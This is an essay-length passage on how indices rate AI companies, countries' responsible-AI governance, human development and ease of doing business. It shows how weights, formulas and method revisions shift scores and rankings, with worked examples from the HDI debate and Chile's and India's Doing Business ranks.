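### Why AI Lab Watch puts Google DeepMind far above Meta

On the website AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman (2025) tracked what seven AI companies were doing about safety, and scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. In its paper, SaferAI rated Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind, at 21% and 20%. The two scorecards use different criteria, so it is a coincidence that Google DeepMind got 20% on both.

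SaferAI gives Meta credit for what its framework states explicitly. Meta describes how a model could contribute to each of several catastrophes, and it scored 41% for risk modelling, compared with Google DeepMind's 13%. Risk modelling makes up a tenth of the total rating, so this difference gives Meta an advantage of almost 3 points. Meta also commits in more detail to looking for new risks after release, while Google DeepMind's framework more often leaves the company free to decide later.

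In AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman assessed what companies did as well as what they promised. For planning for dangerous capabilities that might appear soon, he gave Google DeepMind 26%, the highest score of the seven companies, and Meta 0%. For sharing information about risks and incidents, he gave Google DeepMind 13% and Meta 0%. He weighted each criterion by its importance for safety and by how much it revealed about a company, but he endorsed the site's text more than its numbers. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

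The disagreement is therefore mainly about what to measure, which researchers also find among ratings of companies' environmental and social records. Changing SaferAI's weights could put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, but not by a factor of four. Even if all the weight went to treatment, Google DeepMind's best dimension relative to Meta, Google DeepMind would score 27% and Meta 20%.

The July 2026 grades in the AI Safety Index support this explanation. In Safety Frameworks, the domain that borrows SaferAI's criteria, Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a C-. The gap was wider in Risk Assessment, which covers tests that companies have carried out, where Google DeepMind got a C+ and Meta a D+.

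## Rating governments: the Global Index on Responsible AI

Anyone who rates governments on AI has to decide how much credit to give promises made on paper. The Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank in South Africa, published the second edition of its *Global Index on Responsible AI* in July 2026. The index scores 135 countries from 0 to 100 on their laws, institutions and wider conditions for governing AI responsibly (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026). Norway came first with 75.26 and South Sudan last with 4.04, and the average was about 35. The scores cover national governance, not AI companies or individual AI systems. *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)*, a project page from the partner organisation EWMI, reports that the first edition informed AI policy in Kenya and Colombia.

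### How a country gets its score

The index has five equally weighted dimensions: inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the use of AI in public services. Each dimension combines three pillars:

| Pillar | Weight | Indicators | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy | 60% | 17 | laws, strategies, guidelines and government programmes | local researchers |
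| Civil society engagement | 10% | 5 | work by civil society groups, and their access to policymaking | local researchers |
| Enabling Conditions | 30% | 15 | rule of law, cybersecurity, affordable devices and similar conditions | existing international datasets |

A country then loses part of its score if researchers find credible evidence that its government has used AI in unacceptable ways, such as for social scoring. The deduction is 4% for one documented case and rises to 10% for four or more.

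*Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) gives the full scoring rules. Each AI Policy indicator is worth up to 22 points, 16 for documents and 6 for government initiatives. A law that nobody has implemented can therefore earn 16 out of 22 points, or 73 out of 100. A binding document earns only one point more than a non-binding one of the same type.

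These rules give countries a lot of credit for laws that exist only on paper, the problem Adams and colleagues emphasise most. They found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a country had a framework on a topic, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South. The initiatives were often modest. Seventy countries had run training courses or workshops to implement a framework, but only 28 had set up independent oversight bodies. The formula counts initiatives without weighting them, so three workshops earn the same 6 points as three oversight bodies.

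A government can lose points by publishing a second document on a topic, because the formula averages the scores of the documents that researchers record. Suppose a country has a law that earns the full 16 points and then issues a guideline, which can earn at most 9. Even if the guideline earns all 9, the country's document score falls to 12.5, which takes about half a point off its overall score.

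### What changed after 2024

| | 2024 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 3 dimensions, 19 themes | 5 dimensions, 38 indicators |
| Weight of government policy and action | 80% | 60% |
| Weight of other groups | 20%, including universities and companies | 10%, civil society only |
| National conditions | a multiplier applied to other scores | 30% of the score |
| Government initiatives per topic | one | up to three per framework |
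| Draft laws | government actions | can count as frameworks |

Adeleke and colleagues say that these revisions limit direct comparison of scores, and they don't use overall scores to compare the two editions. Instead, they match 14 of the 2026 indicators to earlier ones and compare simple facts for the 130 countries in both editions, such as whether a country has a framework and whether it is binding. Where an indicator changed substantially, they reclassify the 2024 evidence under the new definition.

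The results show real growth in the number of topics that countries' frameworks cover. The average rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South (83% before rounding) and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North (35%). Adams and colleagues conclude that the South drove much of the expansion, which is true of the total because the South has many more countries. But the average northern country added more topics, 2.9 against 2.1, so the gap between the two averages widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4.

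The growth in binding rules depends even more on how one counts. Adams and colleagues recorded 76 cases in which a country gained enforceable rules on a topic. The EU's AI Act accounts for 51 of them because they count it separately for each member state and each topic. The total is a fair measure of how many people gained legal protection, but a poor measure of how many governments decided to act.

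Keeping the same criteria would not be enough to make the next edition's scores comparable. The Enabling Conditions indicators and four of the five civil society indicators, which together carry 38% of the weight, have scales with at least one end point set by the countries in the edition being scored. Unless the researchers keep the 2026 end points, a new country or a new extreme value could change other countries' scores, as Cedar's entry did in the invented example.

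### Forty-seven ways to rank 135 countries

Adeleke and colleagues also report a statistical audit of the 2026 index, which recalculated the ranking with 47 models. Forty-two of these combine seven ways of normalizing the data, three sets of weights and two kinds of mean:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Normalization | the index's own method, min-max, a scale from zero to the highest value, theoretical end points, z-scores, a scale centred on the median, percentile ranks |
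| Weights of the three pillars | official, equal, random within a set range |
| Combining the pillars | arithmetic or geometric mean |

The other five models work from ranks or pairwise comparisons. Two order countries by their median or average rank across the indicators. Two more use the Borda method, one with the official weights and one with equal weights. This method gives a country points on each indicator for every country ranked below it. The last model uses the Copeland rule, which compares countries two at a time on each pillar.

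Changing the normalization had little effect on the ranking as long as the model kept the official weights and the arithmetic mean. Random weights moved countries further, and equal weights further still. The rank-based methods generally had a larger effect because they ignore how far apart countries' scores are. The Copeland rule and the geometric mean changed the ranking most, especially the geometric mean with equal weights.

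Even with only linear normalizations, about 35% of countries moved more than ten places. The top and bottom of the table were the most stable. These countries had some of the widest ranges:

| Country | Official rank | Published range |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 41 | 28 to 52 |
| China | 42 | 40 to 72 |
| Ukraine | 44 | 26 to 49 |
| North Macedonia | 58 | 31 to 62 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48 to 79 |
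| Mexico | 81 | 63 to 85 |
| Belarus | 111 | 102 to 131 |

Countries' ranks vary more across the 47 models than the published ranges show. Adeleke and colleagues based those ranges on only the 15 models with linear normalization and an arithmetic mean, then dropped each country's highest and lowest rank. They argue that the resulting ranges are easier to interpret and fit the index's own approach, but they leave out every model with a geometric mean.

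The audit also dropped one indicator at a time. Removing the share of electricity from low-carbon sources had the largest effect, moving countries by a combined 34 places. No single indicator has much weight, so this test is much easier to pass than one that changes the weights of whole pillars.

### Why equal weights and geometric means move countries so far

Switching to equal weights cuts AI Policy from 60% to 33% and raises civil society engagement from 10% to 33%. Before any penalty for misuse, a country's score changes by:

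−0.267 × AI Policy + 0.233 × civil society + 0.033 × Enabling Conditions

Countries with many policies but little civil society activity lose the most, and those with the opposite profile gain. The pillar scores that Adams and colleagues publish are enough to recalculate the results:

| Country | AI Policy | Civil society | Enabling Conditions | Official score | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
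| Nigeria | 51.2 | 26.9 | 41.8 | 45.9 | 40.0 |
| China | 50.9 | 33.3 | 48.5 | 43.6 | 39.8 |
| Egypt | 40.0 | 40.4 | 44.1 | 41.3 | 41.5 |
| North Macedonia | 20.9 | 52.9 | 64.6 | 37.2 | 46.1 |
| South Africa | 10.8 | 43.7 | 62.7 | 29.7 | 39.1 |

China and South Africa are 35 places apart in the official ranking but almost tie under equal weights. The press article *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index* (Whitehead, 2026) reported Nigeria's rank of 38th without the published range of 36 to 46. With equal weights, Nigeria would fall behind Egypt and lead South Africa by less than a point.

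Equal weights are not obviously fairer. Adeleke and colleagues gave civil society a low weight partly because the evidence on it is less complete and harder to compare, so equal weights more than triple the influence of some of the weakest data. But the official weights derive from a budget allocation by the index's own core team. Adeleke and colleagues hope to raise the weight of civil society as the data improve, which could move South Africa up the ranking without any change in how it governs AI.

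The geometric mean is a problem here because many countries have a very low score on at least one pillar. At least 18 score zero on AI Policy or civil society engagement, and an ordinary geometric mean would give each of them zero overall. To reduce this effect, the audit added 50 to every pillar score before taking the mean and subtracted 50 afterwards.

The softened geometric mean still lowers the scores of uneven countries more than those of balanced ones. Kosovo scores 0 on AI Policy, 3.1 on civil society and 60.9 on Enabling Conditions, while Tajikistan is more balanced, with 10.6, 6.6 and 38.1. Their official overall scores are nearly equal, at 18.6 for Kosovo and 18.4 for Tajikistan. With the softened geometric mean and the official weights, Kosovo drops to 13.9 and Tajikistan only to 17.3.

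### Mild tests and severe ones

Two other country indices show how much the result of a robustness test depends on how severe the test is. The Global AI Index, by the news company Tortoise Media, ranks countries on their AI capacity. Its seven components have weights from 4% for government strategy to 26% for research. In *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) replaced the fixed weights in the index's 2023 edition with thousands of random ones, then ranked the 62 countries by how often each beat the others.

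About 30% of country pairs changed order. The United States and China stayed first and second, but the United Kingdom fell from fourth to seventh. When Campello and colleagues drew random weights but kept Tortoise's order of importance, the United Kingdom stayed fourth, though 26% of pairs still changed order. Canada and South Korea were so close that moving one percentage point of weight from operating environment to infrastructure made them trade places.

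However, random weights are not neutral, because Campello and colleagues treated all seven components alike, giving each an average weight of one seventh. This lowers research from 26% to about 14% and raises government strategy from 4% to the same level. They also call their new ranking more robust than Tortoise's because it is closer to the simulated rankings, but they built it from those simulations, so it was almost certain to be closer.

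Rost (2026) got a much more reassuring result in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, which rates 31 jurisdictions on how well prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems could have feelings. The index has six categories, two weighted at 20% and four at 15%. When Rost varied the two larger weights by five percentage points, the new rankings had a correlation above 0.99 with the original, where 1 means an identical order.

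The tests differ greatly in how much weight they move from some components to others:

| Index and test | Largest weight ÷ smallest | Weight moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI, equal weights | 6 | 27 points | China and South Africa nearly tie |
| Global AI Index, random weights | 6.5 | at least 22 points on average | about 30% of pairs change order |
| Sentience readiness, two weights changed by 5 points | 1.3 | up to 10 points | correlation above 0.99 |
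| Sentience readiness, equal weights | 1.3 | 7 points | correlation 0.995 |
| Sentience readiness, extreme weights | 1.3 | 30 points | correlation 0.957 |

Switching to equal weights tests the Global Index on Responsible AI more severely than the Sentience Readiness Index, whose weights are already nearly equal. Rost's categories are also strongly correlated, with one common factor explaining 70.7% of their variance. This correlation keeps the ranking more stable, as it did in the Shanghai university ranking. Even so, the extreme weights moved 10 of the 31 jurisdictions into a different readiness tier. Replacing the arithmetic mean with a geometric one gave a correlation of 0.982 with the original results, but Italy fell five places.

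A high correlation can also hide large moves. If South Africa rose 29 places in a ranking of 135 countries and each country it passed fell one place, the correlation between the old and new rankings would still be 0.998. Publishers should therefore report the largest moves as well.

The biggest uncertainty in Rost's index comes from the scoring, not the weights. AI language models produced the initial scores, which Rost and advisers then reviewed. Among the 15 jurisdictions scored at least three times, scores typically varied by 4.39 points between runs. The Netherlands' scores ranged from 30.4 to 50.3. Its published score of 32.35 placed it 19th, but its highest would have put it above the United Kingdom, which ranked first with 49. Rost therefore advises readers to rely on the broad tiers rather than exact ranks.

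### What the 47 models took for granted

The ranges for the Global Index on Responsible AI also leave out uncertainty in the evidence, including uncertainty from missing data. When a country lacks a figure for an Enabling Conditions indicator, the researchers usually fill the gap with the average for similar countries, based on region and income. Only about 4% of these figures are missing, but the gaps are concentrated in a few places. Kosovo lacks seven of the 15 figures and gets 18.3 of its 18.6 points from Enabling Conditions. Antigua and Barbuda and Palestine each moved at least ten places when the audit left the gaps unfilled. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that the method of filling gaps, rather than actual policy, may influence those two results.

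The choice of scorers is harder to test. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the project hired one local expert in each country. Local researchers can read laws in the original language and know where to look for evidence, but a strict or less thorough researcher affects only their own country's score. Several layers of reviewers check the evidence and look for omissions. Stanford CRFM reports a rate of agreement between independent researchers for its transparency index, but Adeleke and colleagues do not give one. Having two people separately score a sample of countries would show how much the choice of researcher matters and help explain score changes when a country gets a new researcher.

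Evidence of government misuse is easier to find in countries with a free press and active campaigners. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge this problem but keep the penalty because they think responsible governments must also refrain from harmful uses of AI. Researchers found cases in 35 countries, including France and the Netherlands, and the penalty decides who comes first:

| Country | Score before penalty | Penalty | Final score |
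|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 77.2 | 10% | 69.5 |
| France | 75.6 | 7% | 70.3 |
| Norway | 75.3 | none | 75.3 |

Norway's lead is less certain than its published range of ranks suggests. The range includes only first place, but the audit applied the same penalties in every model. Without those penalties, the Netherlands would lead and Norway would be third.

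## The Human Development Index and its 2010 formula

The Human Development Index also rates countries. It dates from 1990, and UNDP has changed its method several times. The economist Mahbub ul Haq and a group that included Amartya Sen created it because they thought income per head was too narrow a measure of progress. It gives equal weight to health, education and income. In a single edition in 2010, UNDP replaced three of the four indicators, moved the end points of the scales and changed the formula. Jeni Klugman, who directed the office behind the index, and the office's head of statistics defended the redesign (Klugman and Kovacevic 2011, in *Measuring Wellbeing*).

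### What changed in 2010

| | 1999 to 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Health | life expectancy, 25 to 85 years | life expectancy, 20 to 83.2 years |
| Education | adult literacy (two thirds) and school enrolment (one third), each 0 to 100% | adults' average years of schooling, 0 to 13.2, and the years a child starting school can expect, 0 to 20.6 |
| Income per head | gross domestic product, $100 to $40,000 | gross national income, $163 to $108,211 |
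| Combining the three | arithmetic mean | geometric mean |

Literacy rates no longer distinguished well between countries, since almost half had rates above 95%. Gross national income counts what a country's residents earn, wherever they earn it. For example, the profits of an American-owned company in India count toward India's gross domestic product but toward the national income of the United States.

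Both versions put each dimension on a min-max scale and take the natural logarithm (ln) of income first:

old index = (health + education + income) ÷ 3

new index = (health × education × income)^⅓

UNDP's *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index* works through the new formula for China, which had a life expectancy of 73.5 years and an income of $7,263 per head:

health = (73.5 − 20) ÷ (83.2 − 20) = 0.847

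income = (ln 7,263 − ln 163) ÷ (ln 108,211 − ln 163) = 0.584

With 0.589 for education, the geometric mean of the three numbers is 0.663 and the arithmetic mean is 0.673. UNDP found that switching to the geometric mean had only a moderate effect on ranks.

Klugman and Kovacevic object to the arithmetic mean because it lets a strength in one dimension fully make up for a weakness in another, and access to education means little to someone who is starving. They also favor the geometric mean because raising a maximum lowers every country's score by the same percentage, so it can't change the ranking. Changing a minimum can change the ranking, and a country at the minimum on any dimension scores zero overall. UNDP therefore chose minimums that represent bare subsistence. The income minimum, $163, was the lowest figure on record, from Zimbabwe in 2008.

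### A new history with every report

UNDP warns readers not to compare values or ranks across reports. Instead, each report includes a table of values for past years, recalculated with current data and a single method. UNDP's *Human Development Index trends, 1990–2023* (2025) shows Costa Rica rising from 0.720 in 2000 to 0.776 in 2010 and 0.833 in 2023. *Classification, Detection and Consequences of Data Error*, by Wolff, Chong and Auffhammer, lists the country's score in the 2006 report as 0.841. Comparing that score with the 0.833 in the 2025 report would suggest a slight decline.

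A publisher can recalculate past scores only if it has the data. For long-run trends in the 2010 report, UNDP used a "hybrid" index, which applied the new formula to the old indicators because their records went back further. This gave a consistent trend, but for a slightly different index from the one used in the headline ranking.

UNDP also keeps revising its recalculated scores for past years. In 2000, it put Portugal's 1975 score at 0.73, below Venezuela's. By 2006, it had raised that score to 0.79, well above Venezuela's, as Wolff and colleagues report. Anyone describing a trend should therefore take all the figures from one edition.

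The 2010 end points caused a further problem because the maximums were the highest values any country had reached since 1980. If Japan's life expectancy had risen by a year, the new maximum would have cut China's score by about 0.003 even if nothing had changed in China. In 2014 UNDP fixed the maximums and said it hoped to keep them for at least five years (UNDP (2014)). UNDP's *Technical notes* (2014) describe them as "aspirational goals": 85 years of life, 18 years of expected schooling, 15 years of average schooling and an income of $75,000 per head. UNDP also changed the minimum income to $100.

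Fixed maximums bring back the ceiling that UNDP removed in 2010. UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025) lists Norway's income as $112,710 per head. Since the formula counts only the first $75,000, Norway can no longer raise its score by getting richer.

### Countries near a cut-off

UNDP also sorts countries into categories of development, and organisations have attached money to them. From 2001, the drug company Merck offered discounts of up to 90% to countries in the low category and 75% to those in the medium one. Wolff and colleagues studied 99 countries between 1990 and 2006, when the cut-offs were 0.5 and 0.8, and estimated how many were in the wrong category:

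| Source of error | Comparison | Share in the wrong category |
|---|---|---|
| Data revisions | original and revised data, same formula | 11% |
| Changes of formula | three successive formulas, same data | 21% |
| Cut-offs left unchanged | official cut-offs and adjusted ones | 34% |

The first two figures are the expected numbers of misclassified countries. The researchers estimated the typical size of the error in each country's score, then the probability that the error had put the country on the wrong side of a cut-off. Brazil, with a score of 0.79, had a 37% chance of being in the wrong category because of data revisions and a 46% chance because of formula changes. Norway, with a score of 0.97, had almost no chance of being misclassified. Adding up the probabilities for all 99 countries gives 10.4 for data revisions and 20.7 for formula changes.

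The 34% arose because UNDP had changed the formula twice since 1990 without moving the cut-offs. Wolff and colleagues call all three sources "data error", but this one does not involve wrong data. In 1990, Morocco and Egypt scored closest to 0.5. Under the 1999 formula, their scores for that year become 0.54 and 0.56, so an equivalent cut-off would be about 0.55. By the same reasoning, the upper cut-off should have dropped from 0.8 to 0.70. About a third of the countries had scores between an official cut-off and its adjusted version.

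That share depends on how one adjusts the cut-offs. A journal referee suggested keeping as many countries as possible in their existing categories, which would have meant cut-offs of 0.62 and 0.76. The 21% is also disputable because it treats every improvement to the formula as an error. Wolff and colleagues accept that it may describe only the past, unless UNDP keeps changing the formula in similar ways.

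They urged UNDP to drop the categories. UNDP answered that its 2010 revision had made the classification robust, according to the Royal Economic Society's *The Questionable Reliability Of International Statistics* (2011). By then UNDP was dividing countries into four equal groups, so a country could move up only if another moved down. UNDP (2015) gives this as a reason for its return to fixed cut-offs in 2014, now at 0.550, 0.700 and 0.800. Fixed cut-offs can show general progress, but a small data revision can still move a country into a different category, just as one reviewer's opinion can change an AI company's letter grade.

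### The price of a year of life

The sharpest dispute over the 2010 formula was about what it rewards. Martin Ravallion, who then directed the World Bank's research department, calculated how much extra income would make up for the loss of one year of life expectancy, leaving a country's score unchanged (Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*). Under the old formula, the answer was the same share of income everywhere:

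ln(40,000 ÷ 100) ÷ (85 − 25) ≈ 10%

Under the 2010 formula, it depends on the country:

share of income = ln(income ÷ 163) ÷ (life expectancy − 20)

For China this is 3.80 ÷ 53.5, or 7.1%. Ravallion's figures for other countries range much more widely:

| Country | Value of one year of life expectancy | Share of income per head |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | $0.51 | under 0.3% |
| Liberia | $5.51 | 1.7% |
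| China | about $515 | 7.1% |
| Richest countries | about $9,000 | about 10% |

A policy that shortened Zimbabweans' life expectancy by a year but raised their incomes by 52 cents a year would therefore have increased the country's HDI.

The geometric mean lowers the value of a year of life wherever a country scores worse on income than on health. Ravallion found that the switch from the arithmetic mean lowered it in all but eight of 169 countries. The new end points were not the main cause of the drop, since a year of life would still have been worth about 10% of income with the 2010 end points and the arithmetic mean.

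Zimbabwe is an extreme case because its income was barely above the minimum, so its income score was close to zero and a few more cents of income raised that score by a large percentage. Ravallion's most quoted comparison is that a year of life was worth 17,000 times more in the richest country than in the poorest. The old formula would have produced a gap of 460 times, the same as the gap in income between the two countries, and the new formula made it about 37 times larger.

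In the Aid Watch blog post *The First Law of Development Stats* (2010), Bill Easterly and Laura Freschi accused UNDP of valuing Zimbabweans' lives at 50 cents. Francisco Rodríguez, UNDP's head of research, pointed out in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* that a year of life is not a whole life. His main reply was that the index measures capabilities, meaning people's opportunities to lead lives they value, not the worth of life or income. A little more income greatly expands those opportunities where people lack food and shelter, but hardly expands them in rich countries.

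Rodríguez also defended the geometric mean with the example of a country hit by an HIV epidemic. Such a country should give health more priority than before, but under the arithmetic mean a year of life expectancy counts the same after the epidemic as before it. Under the new formula, if life expectancy falls from 60 to 45 and income stays the same, a year of life expectancy becomes worth 60% more income.

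In his rejoinder, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) argued that this position was inconsistent, because UNDP had given up the arithmetic mean over trade-offs it disliked and so could not then dismiss trade-offs as irrelevant. He added that the weight on longevity had fallen in absolute terms, not only relative to income. This holds for China, where, with the 2010 end points, an extra year of life expectancy adds 0.0053 to the score under the arithmetic mean and 0.0041 under the geometric mean.

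Ravallion's argument is stronger, because a government that wants a higher score will face these trade-offs whatever the index is meant to measure. But his numbers don't show that the arithmetic mean was better, and he agreed that it was flawed.

The two also disagreed about whether the formula made Africa look worse. Ravallion showed that the geometric mean considerably lowered the scores of the least developed countries, many of which are in sub-Saharan Africa. Rodríguez answered that the region's average was 64.1% of the world average under the old formula and 62.3% under the new one. Both can be right, because the switch lowered scores in the rest of the world too.

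Ravallion proposed an alternative by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which also gives more credit for progress from a low level but avoids the extreme trade-offs. Rodríguez objected that Ravallion's version dropped the logarithm of income without justifying the change. A later article, *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs, while UNDP's index produces more sensible rankings. The choice of formula can therefore depend on whether it is judged by its rankings alone or by its trade-offs.

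UNDP kept the geometric mean, but the lower minimum for income made the trade-offs less extreme. In *A Simple Measure of Human Development*, Ghislandi, Sanderson and Scherbov (2018) calculated that a year of life expectancy was worth 6.2% of income in Haiti and 9.3% in Austria under the 2016 method. An extra year of average schooling was worth far more, and in Senegal it would have made up for a 23.3% loss of income.

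### When the formula decides the trend

Recalculating old scores makes a trend consistent, but the direction of the trend can still depend on the formula. Take an invented country with an income of $200 per head and a life expectancy of 50. A year later, life expectancy has fallen to 49, income has risen to $202 and schooling is unchanged. Ignoring changes in how UNDP measures dollars, the three methods give these results:

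| Method | Extra income needed to offset the lost year | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 to 2009 | $21.00 | falls |
| 2010 | $1.42 | rises |
| 2014 | $4.84 | falls |

Using consistent data and the same formula for both years cannot settle whether the country progressed, because the answer depends on which formula is used. The 2010 and 2014 methods use the same type of mean, and they give different answers only because the minimum income is $163 in the 2010 method and $100 in the 2014 method.

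A safety scorecard can have the same problem. Suppose Alder, the invented AI company, raises its top reward for reporting safety flaws from $5,000 to $7,500, which lifts that indicator from 0.1 to 0.15. If the indicators have equal weights, under the arithmetic mean this gain offsets a cut in outside testing from 90% of model releases to 85%. Under the geometric mean, Alder could cut testing to 60% and keep the same score.

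Some publishers might accept that exchange because they think a company with almost no reward scheme should fix that first, but others would be alarmed by it. A publisher that changes its formula should therefore work out a few such exchanges for real companies and publish them with the recalculated scores. Comparing the old and new rankings is not enough, because the order of the companies may hardly change while the easiest way to gain a point changes completely.

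## Doing Business: when revised methods move a country's rank

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries on how easy their laws made it to run a business, and governments competed for higher ranks. In *Chart of the Week #3*, a post for the think tank Center for Global Development, Sandefur and Wadhwa write that Rwanda had a ministry devoted to improving its rank.

By 2017 the index covered 190 economies and ten topics, including starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. A small group of experts in each country, mostly lawyers, consultants and officials, described what the law required of a hypothetical firm. The Bank turned their answers into min-max scores with fixed end points. For the time needed to start a business, 100 days or more scored 0 and half a day scored 100. The Bank then ranked economies by their average score across the ten topics, weighted equally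 (Bretton Woods Project, *World Bank's Doing Business Report*, 2017). Each edition was named for the following year, so the 2018 edition came out in October 2017.

### Three years of revisions

In 2013 an independent panel recommended that the Bank broaden its indicators and drop the overall ranking. The Bank kept the ranking and revised the indicators over three editions:

| Edition | Main changes |
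|---|---|
| 2015 | longer checklists for credit, new measures of shareholder rights and insolvency law, a second city in 11 large countries |
| 2016 | new measures of quality for building permits, electricity, land registration and courts, and a new case study for trade |
| 2017 | tax procedures after filing, and equal treatment of women in three topics |
| 2018 | no major changes |

The Bank had good reasons for these changes. The older indicators mostly counted procedures, days and costs, so a country could score well on building permits without checking whether its buildings were safe.

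The World Bank announced the revisions and published the previous year's scores under both the old and new methods. Its *Changes to the methodology, 2005 - 2017* reports that the rankings under the 2016 and 2017 methods had a correlation very close to 1. Even with a correlation this high, an individual country's rank can still change a lot.

### Chile under two presidents

Michelle Bachelet, a socialist, governed Chile from 2006 to 2010 and again from 2014 to 2018. Sebastián Piñera, a conservative, governed in between. Chile ranked 40th in the 2009 edition, according to the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Ease of Doing Business 2009*, and 37th in the 2013 edition, according to Libertad y Desarrollo's *Doing Business 2013* (2012).

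| Edition | President when the Bank collected the data | Published rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Bachelet | 40 |
| 2013 | Piñera | 37 |
| 2014 | Piñera | 34 |
| 2015 | Bachelet | 41 |
| 2016 | Bachelet | 48 |
| 2017 | Bachelet | 57 |
| 2018 | Bachelet | 55 |

Bachelet's policies are unlikely to have caused the first drop, from 34th to 41st, because the 2015 edition described conditions on 1 June 2014, less than three months after she returned to office.

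The World Bank's re-scored ranks show how much of Chile's fall came from the revised method. In 2014, the Bank used the new method to revise Chile's rank for the previous year from 34th to 39th (Namur, 2014, *Chile pierde liderazgo y cae al cuarto lugar para hacer negocios*). A year later, it again revised the previous year's rank, from 41st to 48th.

| Editions | Published change | Change from re-scoring the earlier year | Change between the years on one method |
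|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2015 | 34 to 41 | 34 to 39 | 39 to 41 |
| 2015 to 2016 | 41 to 48 | 41 to 48 | none |

Re-scoring therefore accounts for 12 of the 14 places Chile lost over these two editions. Some of those 12 may come from corrections to old data, which the Bank also made between editions.

Few people in Chile read the ranking this way. Raineri (2015), in *Doing Business*, acknowledged that the new methods made ranks harder to compare, but treated Chile's fall from 24th in the 2006 edition to 48th in the 2016 one as a warning about its policies. He singled out Bachelet's tax reform, which the Bank had assessed negatively. Her finance minister, Nicolás Eyzaguirre, later said the report had hurt investment and the governing coalition's candidate in the 2017 election, though he couldn't say how much. According to Bloomberg's *Chile Weighs Impact of Controversy Over World Bank Ranking*,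 an economist at the bank BBVA doubted that long-term investors paid much attention to the report.

### Romer's accusation and his recalculation

On 12 January 2018, Paul Romer, the World Bank's chief economist, apologised to Chile in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. He said he could not defend "the integrity" of the process behind the changes and that Bank staff's political motivations might have tainted Chile's ranks (Zumbrun and Talley, 2018, *How World Bank Unfairly Influenced its Own Competitiveness Rankings*).

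Four days later, Romer withdrew the political charge. In *My Unclear Comments about the Doing Business Report*, he wrote that he had seen no sign of manipulation and that the Bank had changed its methods for solid reasons, but should have explained more clearly why Chile's rank fell. He resigned later that month. Augusto Lopez-Claros, who had run the group that produced the index, told Bloomberg that the accusations were "wholly without merit." He attributed Chile's decline to faster reform in countries such as Mexico and Colombia, and to justified changes of method that the Bank had made openly.

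Romer had also recalculated the ranking using only the variables available in all five editions from 2014 to 2018. With the method held constant, Chile fell five places between the 2014 and 2018 editions, compared with 21 in the published ranking (Romer, in *Doing Business*). The Bank's re-scored ranks, likewise based on comparable methods, show a fall of only two places by the 2016 edition.

Romer warned against reading much into his exact figures. Between the 2017 and 2018 editions, when the Bank made no major changes, Chile rose two places in the published ranking but fell in his. Its score on his measure improved, but other countries' scores improved more.

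When Sandefur and Wadhwa went further back, to 2006, and held both the method and the set of countries constant, most of Chile's rise and fall disappeared. They also thought that Romer's talk of political motives was probably speculation and that most other countries' ranks depended much less on the changes than Chile's did.

Another post from the Center for Global Development gave less weight to the discrepancy. It put the largest differences for Chile in Romer's figures at around ten places, whereas the margins of error in the Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators could move a middling country such as Ecuador by 20 to 40 places. A ten-place difference may therefore be a poor guide to how Chile compares with countries ranked near it. It still matters when tracking Chile's rank over time, because journalists and politicians were treating smaller changes as news.

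### India's jump from 130th to 100th

Prime Minister Narendra Modi used India's 30-place rise in the 2018 edition to promote his reforms. The Bank had encouraged readers to credit reform for the rise by issuing a press release headed "India Jumps Doing Business Rankings with Sustained Reform Focus".

Critics had objected that a constant method like the one Sandefur and Wadhwa used for Chile ignores useful new indicators. In *A Change in World Bank Methodology (Not Reform) Explains India's Rise* (Center for Global Development, 2018), the two researchers therefore tried splicing the old and new series together for India. India's credit score for 2014 was 81.25 under the old method and 65 under the new one, so they multiplied its later credit scores by 81.25 ÷ 65 = 1.25. They first found that India rose seven places, but the figure fell to five after a reader spotted an error in their code.

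| India, 2017 to 2018 editions | Earlier rank | Later rank | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| With the Bank's revised 2017 data | 123 | 100 | 23 |
| Spliced series, fixed set of countries | – | – | 5 |

The middle row comes from a later post by Sandefur for the Center for Global Development. By then the Bank had changed India's 2017 score on its website from 55.27 to 56.05. The revised data for all countries put India's starting rank at 123rd, so seven of the 30 places it gained did not reflect progress during the year.

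The title of the splicing post attributes India's rise to methodology, which goes too far. The Bank made no major changes of method between these two editions, so the difference between 23 places and five must come mainly from how Sandefur and Wadhwa built their series. Splicing is itself a choice of method, and it rescales later gains. If India later gained 10 points for credit under the new method, the spliced series would count 12.5, but it would count the same gain as less than 10 for a country whose score the revision had raised.

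Shanta Devarajan, a senior director at the World Bank, called the two posts "neither enlightening nor useful." By Sandefur's account, he argued that ranks naturally depend on what other countries do, that the revisions were improvements and that India had genuinely reformed. Sandefur accepted all three points, which are compatible with his main objection that the published ranks did not measure how far India had moved. The 23-place figure is the better estimate of India's rise on the Bank's own terms. But many countries in the middle of the table had almost the same score, and the spliced result shows how much a rank can depend on such small differences.

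### What the outside audit checked

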